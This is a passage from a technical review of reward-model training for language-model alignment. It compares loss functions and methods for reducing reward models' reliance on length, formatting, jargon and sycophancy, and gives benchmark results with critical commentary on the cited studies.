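*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also examines the distance between representations, but focuses on how it grows during training. The reward is the product of the head's length, the representation's length and the cosine of the angle between them. In the paper's experiments, the head's length stayed close to its initial value of 1, so training increased the margins mainly by pushing the representations of chosen and rejected responses apart. The average distance and its variance both grew throughout training.

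They argue that the lengths of the representations become too widely dispersed, which makes rewards unreliable on new text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ × [ (1/2n) Σᵢ ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) + r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ) ]²,

where n is the number of pairs in the batch and λ is a small constant, 0.001 in the main experiments. The penalty is λ times the square of the batch's average reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar term, but theirs centres each pair separately, whereas this one lets a high-scoring pair offset a low-scoring one.

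Hong and colleagues say the penalty acts most strongly on responses with extreme rewards, but the formula doesn't quite support this. The penalty's derivative with respect to each reward is the same across the batch and depends only on the average reward. For example, rewards of 10 and −10 incur no penalty, while two rewards of 1 do. The gradient with respect to the head u is 2λ⟨u, h̄⟩h̄, where h̄ is the average representation in the batch, so the penalty makes the head's scores depend less on what all the responses have in common. The lengths of the representations did vary less in the regularised models, but the reason is less clear than the paper suggests.

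### Tests on new prompts and new writers

Hong and colleagues trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs, with responses from 17 language models and labels from a gold reward model. To test generalisation, they then varied the prompts and the models that wrote the responses. For three of the four tests, they report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table converts τ to ranking accuracy, (1 + τ)/2, and averages over four starting models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

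| Loss | Same prompts, same writers | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| With batch-sum penalty | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Hinge | 83.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Normalised rewards | 81.0 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| With added classification loss | 82.9 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

The hinge loss is zero once the margin, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), reaches a set value. Normalisation divides the margin by √(r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)²), so that multiplying both rewards by the same factor can't reduce the loss.

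New prompts barely affected accuracy, but responses from new language models lowered it by about five points. The batch-sum penalty raised accuracy in every test condition, by less than a point on average and by at most 1.2 points for any one starting model. Changing the loss recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on responses from new models, so training on responses from more language models may help more.

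Hong and colleagues also tested models with 8 billion parameters on RM-Bench, where a pair of responses is hard if the wrong one has the more attractive style and easy if the right one does.

| Training | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
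| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 5% applies only to the hard pairs. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell by almost as much, and the overall score didn't change. This would happen if the penalty made the reward model rely less on style without making it better at recognising correct answers. The Bradley-Terry model was a checkpoint released by another group, so it may differ in other ways, but the same trend appears among the three models trained with the penalty.

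A reward model that relies less on style could still improve a policy. After reinforcement learning with the regularised 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's responses were 40% shorter than with the Bradley-Terry model, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 7% higher. With smaller models, the gold reward stalled halfway through training under the Bradley-Terry reward model but kept rising under the regularised one.

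Xie and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback with the penalty and found no benefit on RewardBench (72.2% with it, 72.3% without). RewardBench doesn't report pairs with misleading style separately, so the kind of change seen on RM-Bench might not show up in its scores.

### Margins and label smoothing

Other variants change the prediction error. Some datasets include ratings as well as preferences, and the difference in ratings can serve as a target margin m. One version replaces the loss with −ln σ(d − m), where d is the current reward margin, so that the model has to score clearly unequal responses further apart. Another multiplies the ordinary loss by m. Label smoothing, which GRAM applied to a pairwise judge, lowers the target probability from 1 to 1 − ε.

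The next table shows the effect on a single pair with d = 1.0 and ‖Δh‖ = 2.0. It uses m = 2, μ = 1.1 and ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Change to the gradient | Length of the head gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 0.27 × 2.0 = 0.54 |
| Margin inside the sigmoid | Prediction error becomes σ(m − d) | 0.73 × 2.0 = 1.46 |
| Hinge | Prediction error becomes 1 below the margin and 0 above it | 1.00 × 2.0 = 2.00 |
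| Margin as a weight | Multiplies the whole gradient by m | 2 × 0.27 × 2.0 = 1.08 |
| Label smoothing | Subtracts ε from the prediction error | 0.17 × 2.0 = 0.34 |
| NormBT | Replaces the distance with its running mean | 0.27 × 1.1 = 0.30 |
| Batch-sum penalty | Adds a term along the average representation | 0.54 before the added term |

Label smoothing weakens each update by the same amount until the reward margin reaches the value that minimises the smoothed loss, about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Beyond that point the gradient changes sign and pulls the rewards back together, so Xie and colleagues' description of label smoothing as weakening every update equally holds only for smaller margins.

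Studies report conflicting results for these variants. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy after training on Unified-Feedback. The first two columns of results come from Xie and colleagues. The others come from Yang and colleagues, as reprinted in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Loss | Gemma-2B, 80,000 pairs | Llama-3.2-3B, 80,000 pairs | Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs |
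|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.3 | 74.7 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Margin inside the sigmoid | 71.2 | 74.2 | 66.1 | 70.2 |
| Margin as a weight | 72.5 | 74.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 70.6 |

Putting the margin inside the sigmoid slightly lowered accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiments but raised it by about two points in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Xie and colleagues suspect that the margin made their models overfit to noisy ratings. Using the margin as a weight made almost no difference. Label smoothing helped only when training on 400,000 pairs.

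The Bradley-Terry row suggests that training settings matter more than these changes to the loss. With the same starting model and dataset, Xie and colleagues got a higher score from 80,000 pairs than Yang and colleagues got from 400,000. Xie and colleagues had searched extensively for the best learning rate. A builder should search as thoroughly with the ordinary loss before concluding that another one is better.

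Loss variants that change the prediction error can also be combined with NormBT, which changes the distance term. Adding NormBT to label smoothing raised the Gemma-2B model's overall score from 70.0% to 73.5% and its reasoning score from 72.3% to 81.0%. Adding it to either version of the margin loss raised the overall score by about one point.

### Treating each response as a separate example

Sun and colleagues propose dropping the comparison from the loss altogether. A classifier learns to label chosen responses as good and rejected ones as bad, and its raw score serves as the reward. The loss on a pair is

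−ln σ(r(x, y⁺)) − ln σ(−r(x, y⁻)).

The gradient now has two prediction errors instead of one. A training step moves the head by an amount proportional to

[1 − σ(r(x, y⁺))] h(x, y⁺) − σ(r(x, y⁻)) h(x, y⁻).

If both rewards are zero, the classification update equals 0.5Δh, where Δh is the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. This is the same as the Bradley-Terry update. But suppose the prompt is easy and both responses are good, with a reward of 5 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry error is 0.27. Under classification, the error is 0.007 for the chosen response and 0.98 for the rejected one, so the update comes almost entirely from lowering the rejected response's reward. This will usually lower the chosen response's reward too, because the two representations are similar.

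The classifier has to score chosen responses above zero and rejected ones below zero on every prompt, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss only constrains the difference between their scores. In return, the classifier's scores can be compared across prompts, because they estimate how likely a response is to win a random comparison. Builders can also use any standard classifier and don't need both a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt.

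The justification for training a reward model as a classifier is that it only has to put responses in the right order. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely with annotators will also agree with the true order, but the proof requires the model to disagree with the annotators on fewer than 15% of pairs and the annotators to be highly accurate on nearly all pairs. The theorem explains why classification can work, but many of the reward models in this report disagree with their test labels on 20% to 35% of pairs, so it gives little assurance about a typical reward model.

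In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two datasets and several levels of label noise, Sun and colleagues found classification an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry. They trained the reward models on fixed text representations, so the results don't show how the loss affects a network whose representations are also being trained. Hong and colleagues trained the whole network, and their last variant adds the same classification loss to Bradley-Terry. This addition lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in distribution and by up to 1.5 points on new writers. They attribute the drop to even more widely dispersed representations. Another possible cause is the classification loss's use of a single threshold for all prompts. The experiment doesn't test classification by itself, but it gives no reason to combine the two losses.

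### Learning from ratings of separate qualities

A preference label doesn't reveal why one response is better, so it can't separate correctness from length when the two always occur together. Zhang and colleagues add this information by training a second head to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Both heads use the same hidden representation, and the loss is

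−ln σ(⟨u, Δh⟩) + ‖W h(x, y) − a‖²,

where a is the list of ratings for a response and W has one row per attribute. The ratings can come from different prompts and responses than the preference pairs. After training, a builder can score responses with the preference head, the average of the attribute scores, or a mixture of the two.

To predict the ratings, the network has to represent correctness and verbosity separately, which makes it easier for the preference head to use one without the other. This works only if the rated responses include some that are correct and short, or wrong and long, because ratings can't separate two attributes that always occur together.

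Zhang and colleagues prove two results about joint training. The first says that, if the preference and attribute data are positively related and both heads reach their optimum,

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − s,

where c and s are constants. They use this to explain why the preference head works well by itself. However, the guarantee is weak if s is large. With c = 0.5 and s = 2, preference scores of 3 and 1 guarantee attribute averages of only −0.5 and −1.5. The actual averages could be 0.2 and 1.0, so the response with the higher preference score would have the lower attribute score.

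The second result is that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower mean squared error than separate training, because both datasets carry information about the same network. The proof assumes that the same network weights are right for both tasks, which may not hold if the annotators who compared responses valued different things from those who rated them.

### Policy tests away from the training data

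The most useful evidence for joint training comes from a test in which other methods failed. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on the Skywork pairs and used them on prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback. The attribute ratings labelled responses already in the Skywork data and added no new text. A gold reward model scored the results of reinforcement learning and of best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses.

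- The hidden-state regularisation of Yang and colleagues improved the policy in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n selection the gold score fell as n increased.
- A method that learns separate rewards for quality and length did the opposite, with a modest improvement in best-of-n selection and a decline in reinforcement learning.
- Averaging a preference model and an attribute model, each trained separately, worked in reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection it did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak.
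- The jointly trained model did best in both tests, and its preference head did about as well as the mixture of both heads.

With Mistral-7B as the starting model, neither the ordinary nor the regularised Bradley-Terry model clearly failed, although joint training still did better. The failures may therefore occur mostly in small reward models.

Joint training also raised the preference head's accuracy on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B and 40,000 preference pairs, the score rose from 64.2% to 71.0%, and more than half of the gain came from safety. With 400,000 pairs, it rose from 68.2% to 72.8%. But the joint models also trained on 20,000 or 240,000 rated responses that the Bradley-Terry models never saw, so the loss may not account for the whole gain. A fairer baseline would also train on preference pairs made from those ratings. The 72.8% score is also only half a percentage point above what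 Xie and colleagues got from a carefully tuned Bradley-Terry model with 80,000 pairs.

The attribute head gained more. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 preference pairs, its average score on RewardBench reached 79.9%, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on the ratings alone. On RM-Bench, its score rose from 52.0% to 64.4%. This helps builders who want separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity but have only a few thousand ratings, because preference pairs are cheaper to collect and can improve the representation the attribute head uses.

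### Which loss to use

The standard Bradley-Terry loss with a well-tuned learning rate is a sensible starting point. NormBT is easy to add and worth testing when the pairs contain subtle errors and the labels are reliable. The batch-sum penalty is worth testing when the reward model favours long or heavily formatted responses, as long as the builder also checks accuracy on easy pairs. If attribute ratings already exist, joint training is the most promising option for a small reward model that will score unfamiliar prompts. Each comparison needs several random seeds, because results can vary more between runs with the same loss than between different losses.

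None of these losses addresses rewording directly. Wu and colleagues add a term that trains the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar rewards. This term made reward models more robust to paraphrases and to some quite different changes in the input, but it didn't improve robustness on safety pairs, which the training data didn't explicitly cover. Other added terms target a particular surface feature, such as length.

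| Loss | What it favours | Evidence in distribution | Evidence under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Pairs with distant representations, early in training | A strong default when well tuned | Little loss on new prompts, a clear loss on responses from new writers |
| NormBT | Close and distant pairs equally, given the same error | Better best-of-n selection | Better on RewardBench reasoning, with smaller and uneven gains elsewhere |
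| Batch-sum penalty | Rewards that average zero in each batch | Almost no change | Small gains on new prompts and writers; better on misleading style but worse on easy pairs |
| Margin from ratings | Pairs with a large difference in ratings | Worse best-of-n selection than NormBT | Inconsistent between studies |
| Label smoothing | Moderate margins | Worse best-of-n selection than NormBT | Harmful in most comparisons, helpful with the largest dataset |
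| Classification | Good responses above zero and bad ones below, on every prompt | Effective on fixed representations; slightly harmful when added to Bradley-Terry | Slightly harmful when added to Bradley-Terry |
| Joint training with ratings | Representations that separate several qualities | Policies kept improving when those trained with Bradley-Terry declined | Best policy results on unfamiliar prompts, but with extra labels |

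## Finding and removing reliance on surface features

An explicit reward model avoids the implicit reward's dependence on exact tokens, but it can still learn to prefer responses for their length, formatting or tone. Ordinary test pairs seldom reveal this, because the preferred responses in those pairs also tend to be long and polished. The errors appear when the better answer is short, or when a policy has learned to pad its responses. Correcting them is hard because people sometimes do prefer a longer or better organised answer.

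### From length to many features

Researchers studied response length first. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 which found that reward models favour verbose responses. In some of those experiments, replacing the reward model with a simple measure of surface features did little harm to the policy.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) looked for several features at once. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended ones, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a linear regression of the reward on these labels. In a reward model trained on the dataset, harmlessness added 2.09 points to a response's reward and eloquence added 0.81.

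The reward model also ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, but surface features can't explain all of these disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model misranked both before and after training on the dataset, so many of those labels may be wrong. A regression on one trained model also can't separate general rules from what the model memorised about particular pairs.

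### Counterfactual memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues separate the two by comparing reward models that trained on a pair with reward models that did not. Let p = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) be the probability that a reward model gives to the human choice. The counterfactual memorisation of the pair is

(average p over models that trained on it) − (average p over models that did not).

Suppose the average is 0.95 for models that trained on the pair and 0.55 for models that did not. Memorisation is then 0.40, and the models had to see the pair to rank it with confidence. A pair with averages of 0.97 and 0.95 has a memorisation of only 0.02 because general rules already cover it. A pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.28 also has a memorisation of 0.02, but the models get it wrong whether or not they trained on it. The researchers therefore analyse both averages as well as the difference.

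They used two datasets in which people rated responses to their own prompts. The PRISM dataset has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of the COMMUNITY dataset has 137,000 pairs, with responses only from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets and left each pair out of 5 of them. They kept each person's pairs together, so a model that wasn't trained on a pair couldn't have learned that person's taste from their other pairs.

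They then measured 84 features of every response, including length, emotion, politeness, refusals and flattery, and added the datasets' own information about users and models. A small neural network predicted the two averages from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it, to calculate each feature's contribution. The table shows the average size of the contributions from the most important feature groups.

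| Feature group | PRISM dataset, trained on | PRISM dataset, held out | COMMUNITY, trained on | COMMUNITY, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | same model throughout | same model throughout |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
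| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

### What the reward models memorised

The strength of the human preference mattered much more for pairs the models had trained on than for held-out pairs. The models were therefore using their memorisation capacity on easy pairs, where people clearly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the subtle ones. They suggest that widening the margin on an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss.

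The set-up contributes to this result on the PRISM dataset, because the researchers used the difference in ratings as the target margin in the loss, which makes training push harder on pairs with larger differences. But the pattern also appears on COMMUNITY, which has no such ratings. Label noise could be another cause. If people disagree about close pairs, their labels conflict and are harder to fit.

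On the PRISM dataset, the strongest cue was the identity of the model that wrote each response. The reward models' inputs did not include the models' names, so they must have relied on differences in style. They ranked about nine in ten pairs of language models the same way people did, so style is a useful cue on this dataset. But it leads to errors when a weaker model gives the better answer, and it doesn't help in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, where every candidate comes from the same policy.

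COMMUNITY has no differences between models for a reward model to exploit, but memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference from other users in their English or topics. The reward models seem to have learned something about how the dataset was put together.

Length and compliance, by contrast, contributed more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The reward models had learned that longer responses and responses that do what the user asks are better, and they relied on these rules for unfamiliar pairs. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as a refusal that the user preferred. In a separate analysis that did not start from a list of features, the pairs that needed memorising had short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

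Verhoeven and colleagues built these small reward models from Llama-3.2-1B by training low-rank adapters with 2% as many parameters as the model. Earlier research suggests that adapters memorise less than full fine-tuning does at the same accuracy, so full fine-tuning could make the problem worse. On the other hand, the researchers trained for three epochs although validation accuracy peaked after one, and the extra training encourages memorisation. It also lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on the PRISM dataset and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY.

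A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and slightly more memorisation. Larger reward models might behave differently. The analysis finds only associations, so it can't prove that length itself caused any particular ranking.

### Five features in rewritten responses

Researchers can isolate the effect of a feature by changing it and leaving the rest of the response alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, so both versions carry any traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

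Four reward models trained on the Skywork pairs preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. They also preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

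The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

An imbalance as slight as 54.4% can have a large effect on this test because the two rewrites differ in little besides jargon, so even a tiny weight on jargon can decide the ranking. The test measures how often the rewrite with more of a feature scores higher, not by how much, so it can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one.

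Language models acting as judges had similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

### Repair with counterfactual pairs

To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on pairs that contradict the shortcut. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response marked as better. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature.

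In the earlier example, where the reward is a × correctness + b × length, the original pairs have a reward difference of a + b. A counterfactual pair compares a short correct response with a long wrong one, so its difference is a − b. Starting from a = b = 1, training on counterfactual pairs raises a and lowers b at the same rate. The length bias is gone at a = 2, b = 0, but the loss keeps falling as b turns negative, so further training produces a model that penalises length. Adding an equal number of original pairs would bring b back to zero.

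The next table gives the changes after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Feature added | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

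The repair worked for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did, so lowering their preference for it moved them further from human preferences. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. A single model fine-tuned on 1,500 pairs for length, jargon and vagueness improved on all three, and its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

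The human judgements of length are too noisy to tell whether that repair helped. The published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, while three judges flipping coins would all agree on 25%. Judges agreed most about vagueness, but those judges were the paper's own authors, because the questions needed expertise in language processing.

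### Splitting off the reward that needs no prompt

Counterfactual pairs require a builder to name the feature first. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, avoid this by asking how much of a reward margin depends on the prompt. They write the margin as

Δr(x, y⁺, y⁻) = Δr_free(y⁺, y⁻) + Δr_related(x, y⁺, y⁻).

A reward model's preference between two responses can be split into the preference it would have without the prompt and what the prompt adds. In a model that relies only on length or formatting, the first part is large and the second is almost zero. Increasing either part lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss doesn't push the model to use the prompt when the responses alone are enough to predict which one was preferred.

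Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 2.0 higher than the rejected one in each of two pairs. Without the prompt, it would score the chosen response 1.8 higher in the first pair, so the prompt contributes only 0.2. In the second pair, it would score the chosen response 0.5 lower without the prompt, so the prompt contributes 2.5. The method prioritises training on pairs with a smaller prompt-free gap, so it would favour the second pair.

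Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs and shorter in the rest. A model that has begun to favour length will have a large prompt-free gap when the chosen response is longer, and a small or negative gap when it is shorter. Prioritising small gaps therefore gives more influence to the pairs that contradict the length bias, without anyone having to specify length as the feature to correct. They report that the method removes an existing length bias that ordinary training leaves in place.

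The method has two likely weaknesses. The reward model should learn that some responses, such as incoherent ones, are worse whatever the prompt, and the method may hinder this. The method may also prioritise wrong labels, because a mislabelled pair can have a negative prompt-free gap. A builder with noisy data should check a sample of the highest-priority pairs by hand.

### Invariant kernels

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses one loss to correct for several named features. Its method, PRISM, is unrelated to the PRISM dataset.

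The theory treats a change of length or tone as an operation g that should leave the reward alone. A kernel κ measures how similar two responses are. Averaging it over all the operations in a group G gives

K(y⁺, y⁻) = ∫∫ κ(g y⁺, g′ y⁻) dμ(g) dμ(g′),

where μ spreads the average evenly over the group. Padding either response leaves K unchanged, because the average already includes every padded version. Text fits this theory only loosely, since every operation in a group must have an inverse, and no operation can restore the detail that a summary has dropped.

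Nobody can compute the integral for real text, so the PRISM method measures each surface feature Φ_j directly and uses

K = Σ_j α_j exp(−(Φ_j(y⁺) − Φ_j(y⁻))² / ω_j²),

where the weights α_j sum to 1 and ω_j sets the scale. This K is 1 if the two responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Unlike the kernel in the theory, it changes when someone pads a response. With d as the reward margin, the loss is

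−ln σ(d − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ_j corr(r, Φ_j)².

The first term requires a slightly larger margin when the responses look alike on the surface, because something other than surface features must then explain the preference. The second penalises any correlation, within a batch, between the rewards and a surface feature. The second term probably accounts for most of the effect, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so the kernel in the first term can raise the prediction error on an undecided pair only from 0.50 to 0.52.

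A reward model trained from Llama-3 8B with the PRISM method scored 87.8% on RewardBench. An ordinary reward model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data scored 84.7%, and one trained with the hidden-state regularisation of Yang and colleagues scored 87.0%. On RM-Bench, the PRISM model averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best of twelve other reward models, which had different training data.

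On RM-Bench, the correlations of reward with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. Yet the method still scored 90.6% on the easy pairs, where the correct response has the more attractive style, and only 46.9% on the hard pairs, where the incorrect response does. A reward can evidently be uncorrelated with length across a dataset and still depend on style within pairs of answers to the same prompt. Formatting may be part of the reason, because the researchers did not measure it.

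### Sensitivity during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) argues that a long or well-formatted response does no harm in training if the reward model would prefer it even without the length or formatting. It therefore measures how much the current reward model relies on the surface features of each chosen response.

Before training, simple rules produce up to six altered versions of the response. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition or neutralise the tone. During training, the reward model scores each version against the same rejected response. If m is the original reward margin and m_k the margin with version k, the sensitivity of the pair is

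s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of versions with m_k < 0),

and the pair's Bradley-Terry loss gets the weight max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the original margin is 1.0 and two altered versions have margins of 0.8 and −0.2. The average change is 0.7, and half of the versions reverse the preference. With μ = 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the weight is 0.2. NormBT also reweights pairs, but according to the distance between the representations of the two responses in each pair.

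The researchers trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | 4B, Bradley-Terry | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, Bradley-Terry | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
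| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

DynaCF raised accuracy on the hard pairs without lowering it on the easy ones. The batch-sum penalty of Hong and colleagues, by contrast, lowered accuracy on easy pairs about as much as it raised it on hard ones. DynaCF therefore seems to improve the model's judgement as well as reduce its reliance on style. The larger model improved less, and hardly at all on RewardBench 2.

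When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, lower than with no correction. An untrained reward head has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities are misleading. Updating them throughout training takes about 12% more computation.

The formula measures sensitivity in units of reward. If training doubles all the rewards, every average change also doubles, and more pairs drop to the minimum weight even though the rankings haven't changed. Dividing the average changes by the typical margin in the batch might prevent this in longer runs. The rules for altering chat responses require only a 55% overlap in tokens with the original, so an altered version may lose real content, and the method would then treat a justified change in reward as a shortcut.

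### Subtracting a direction

The remaining repair needs no retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in the hidden representation that stands for a surface feature and remove it. For length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model make them more verbose. The probe p is the average representation of the verbose solutions minus that of the concise ones, scaled to length 1. The corrected representation is

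h − α⟨p, h⟩p,

where α = 1 removes the direction completely. With a linear head u, this gives the same rewards as replacing the head with u − α⟨u, p⟩p. A builder can therefore make the correction once, and scoring costs no more than before.

Suppose the two coordinates of h are quality and length, and the head is (1, 0.5). A long wrong answer (0, 3) gets a reward of 1.5, and a short correct one (1, 0) gets 1.0. Removing the probe direction (0, 1) from the head leaves (1, 0), so the correct answer still gets 1.0 but the wrong one gets 0.

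Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. An older one, built on DeBERTa, favoured verbose solutions. Several newer ones sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

The probe reduced both faults. On RewardBench 2, which is not limited to mathematics, it cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the newer models, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as it should for a model that undervalues length. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

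When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. For general chat prompts, the researchers had to build a new probe from chat responses, so a length direction found in mathematics evidently doesn't work equally well in every domain. The new probe improved the length-controlled win rate of four of the five models.

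### Where probes fail

Removing a probe's direction removes everything that lies along it. If the verbose solutions in the example were also better, the probe might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing it would change the head from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3), which gives quality less than half its former weight and penalises length. A long correct answer at (1, 3) would then score −0.5, below the score of 0 for an empty answer at (0, 0).

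The reward models also preferred confident answers even when these were wrong, so Fein and colleagues removed the directions for low, medium and high confidence. They then measured the correlation between the confidence each model preferred and the correctness of the answer. For one 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For one built on Llama, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, because confidence had carried useful information in that model. Removing half of the direction (α = 0.5) left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

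The method did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. No probe reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. The models' representations of deference to the user overlap with signals that the models need.

Reward models' preference for particular writing styles also seems too complex for one direction to capture. Fein and colleagues compared each response's probability under one language model with its probability under nine others to measure how typical the response was of that model. The average correlation between this measure and reward was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models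 detect who wrote a response.

### When length or format is a real reason

All of these repairs face the objection that people may have good reasons to prefer the longer or better formatted response. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer detailed answers, which take more words. If every detailed answer had 300 words and every thin one had 100, a reward uncorrelated with length would have to give both kinds the same average score.

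PRISM is the method most open to this objection. Besides length and sycophancy, the features it decorrelates from the reward include creativity and helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4o, and most builders want to reward both. Its higher benchmark scores suggest that the small decorrelation penalty did little damage, but a stronger penalty could do more.

One approach is to hold a response's content fixed and change only its surface features. Fein and colleagues want to ensure that extra words alone never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, but they don't aim for a reward that ignores length. DynaCF similarly reduces a preference pair's weight only if the preference depends on surface features.

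*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests using people's preferences as the target for correction. By that standard, the reward models' preference for jargon needed correcting, because people chose the jargon version less than half as often as the models did. Their preference for lists did not, and correcting it did harm.

Whether a reward model should favour a surface feature can also depend on the prompt. A numbered list suits a recipe better than a message of condolence, and the decomposition by Mao and colleagues counts such a preference as related to the prompt. It would discourage only a preference for lists that holds regardless of the prompt.

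These replies support removing the reward for padding more clearly than they support removing the reward for length. For the length test, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so people were judging filler. Their dislike of filler doesn't show how much they value an extra example or a caveat. To find that out, a builder would need a second set of pairs in which the longer answer adds something useful. The corrected reward model should still prefer the longer answer in those pairs.

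### When one shortcut replaces another

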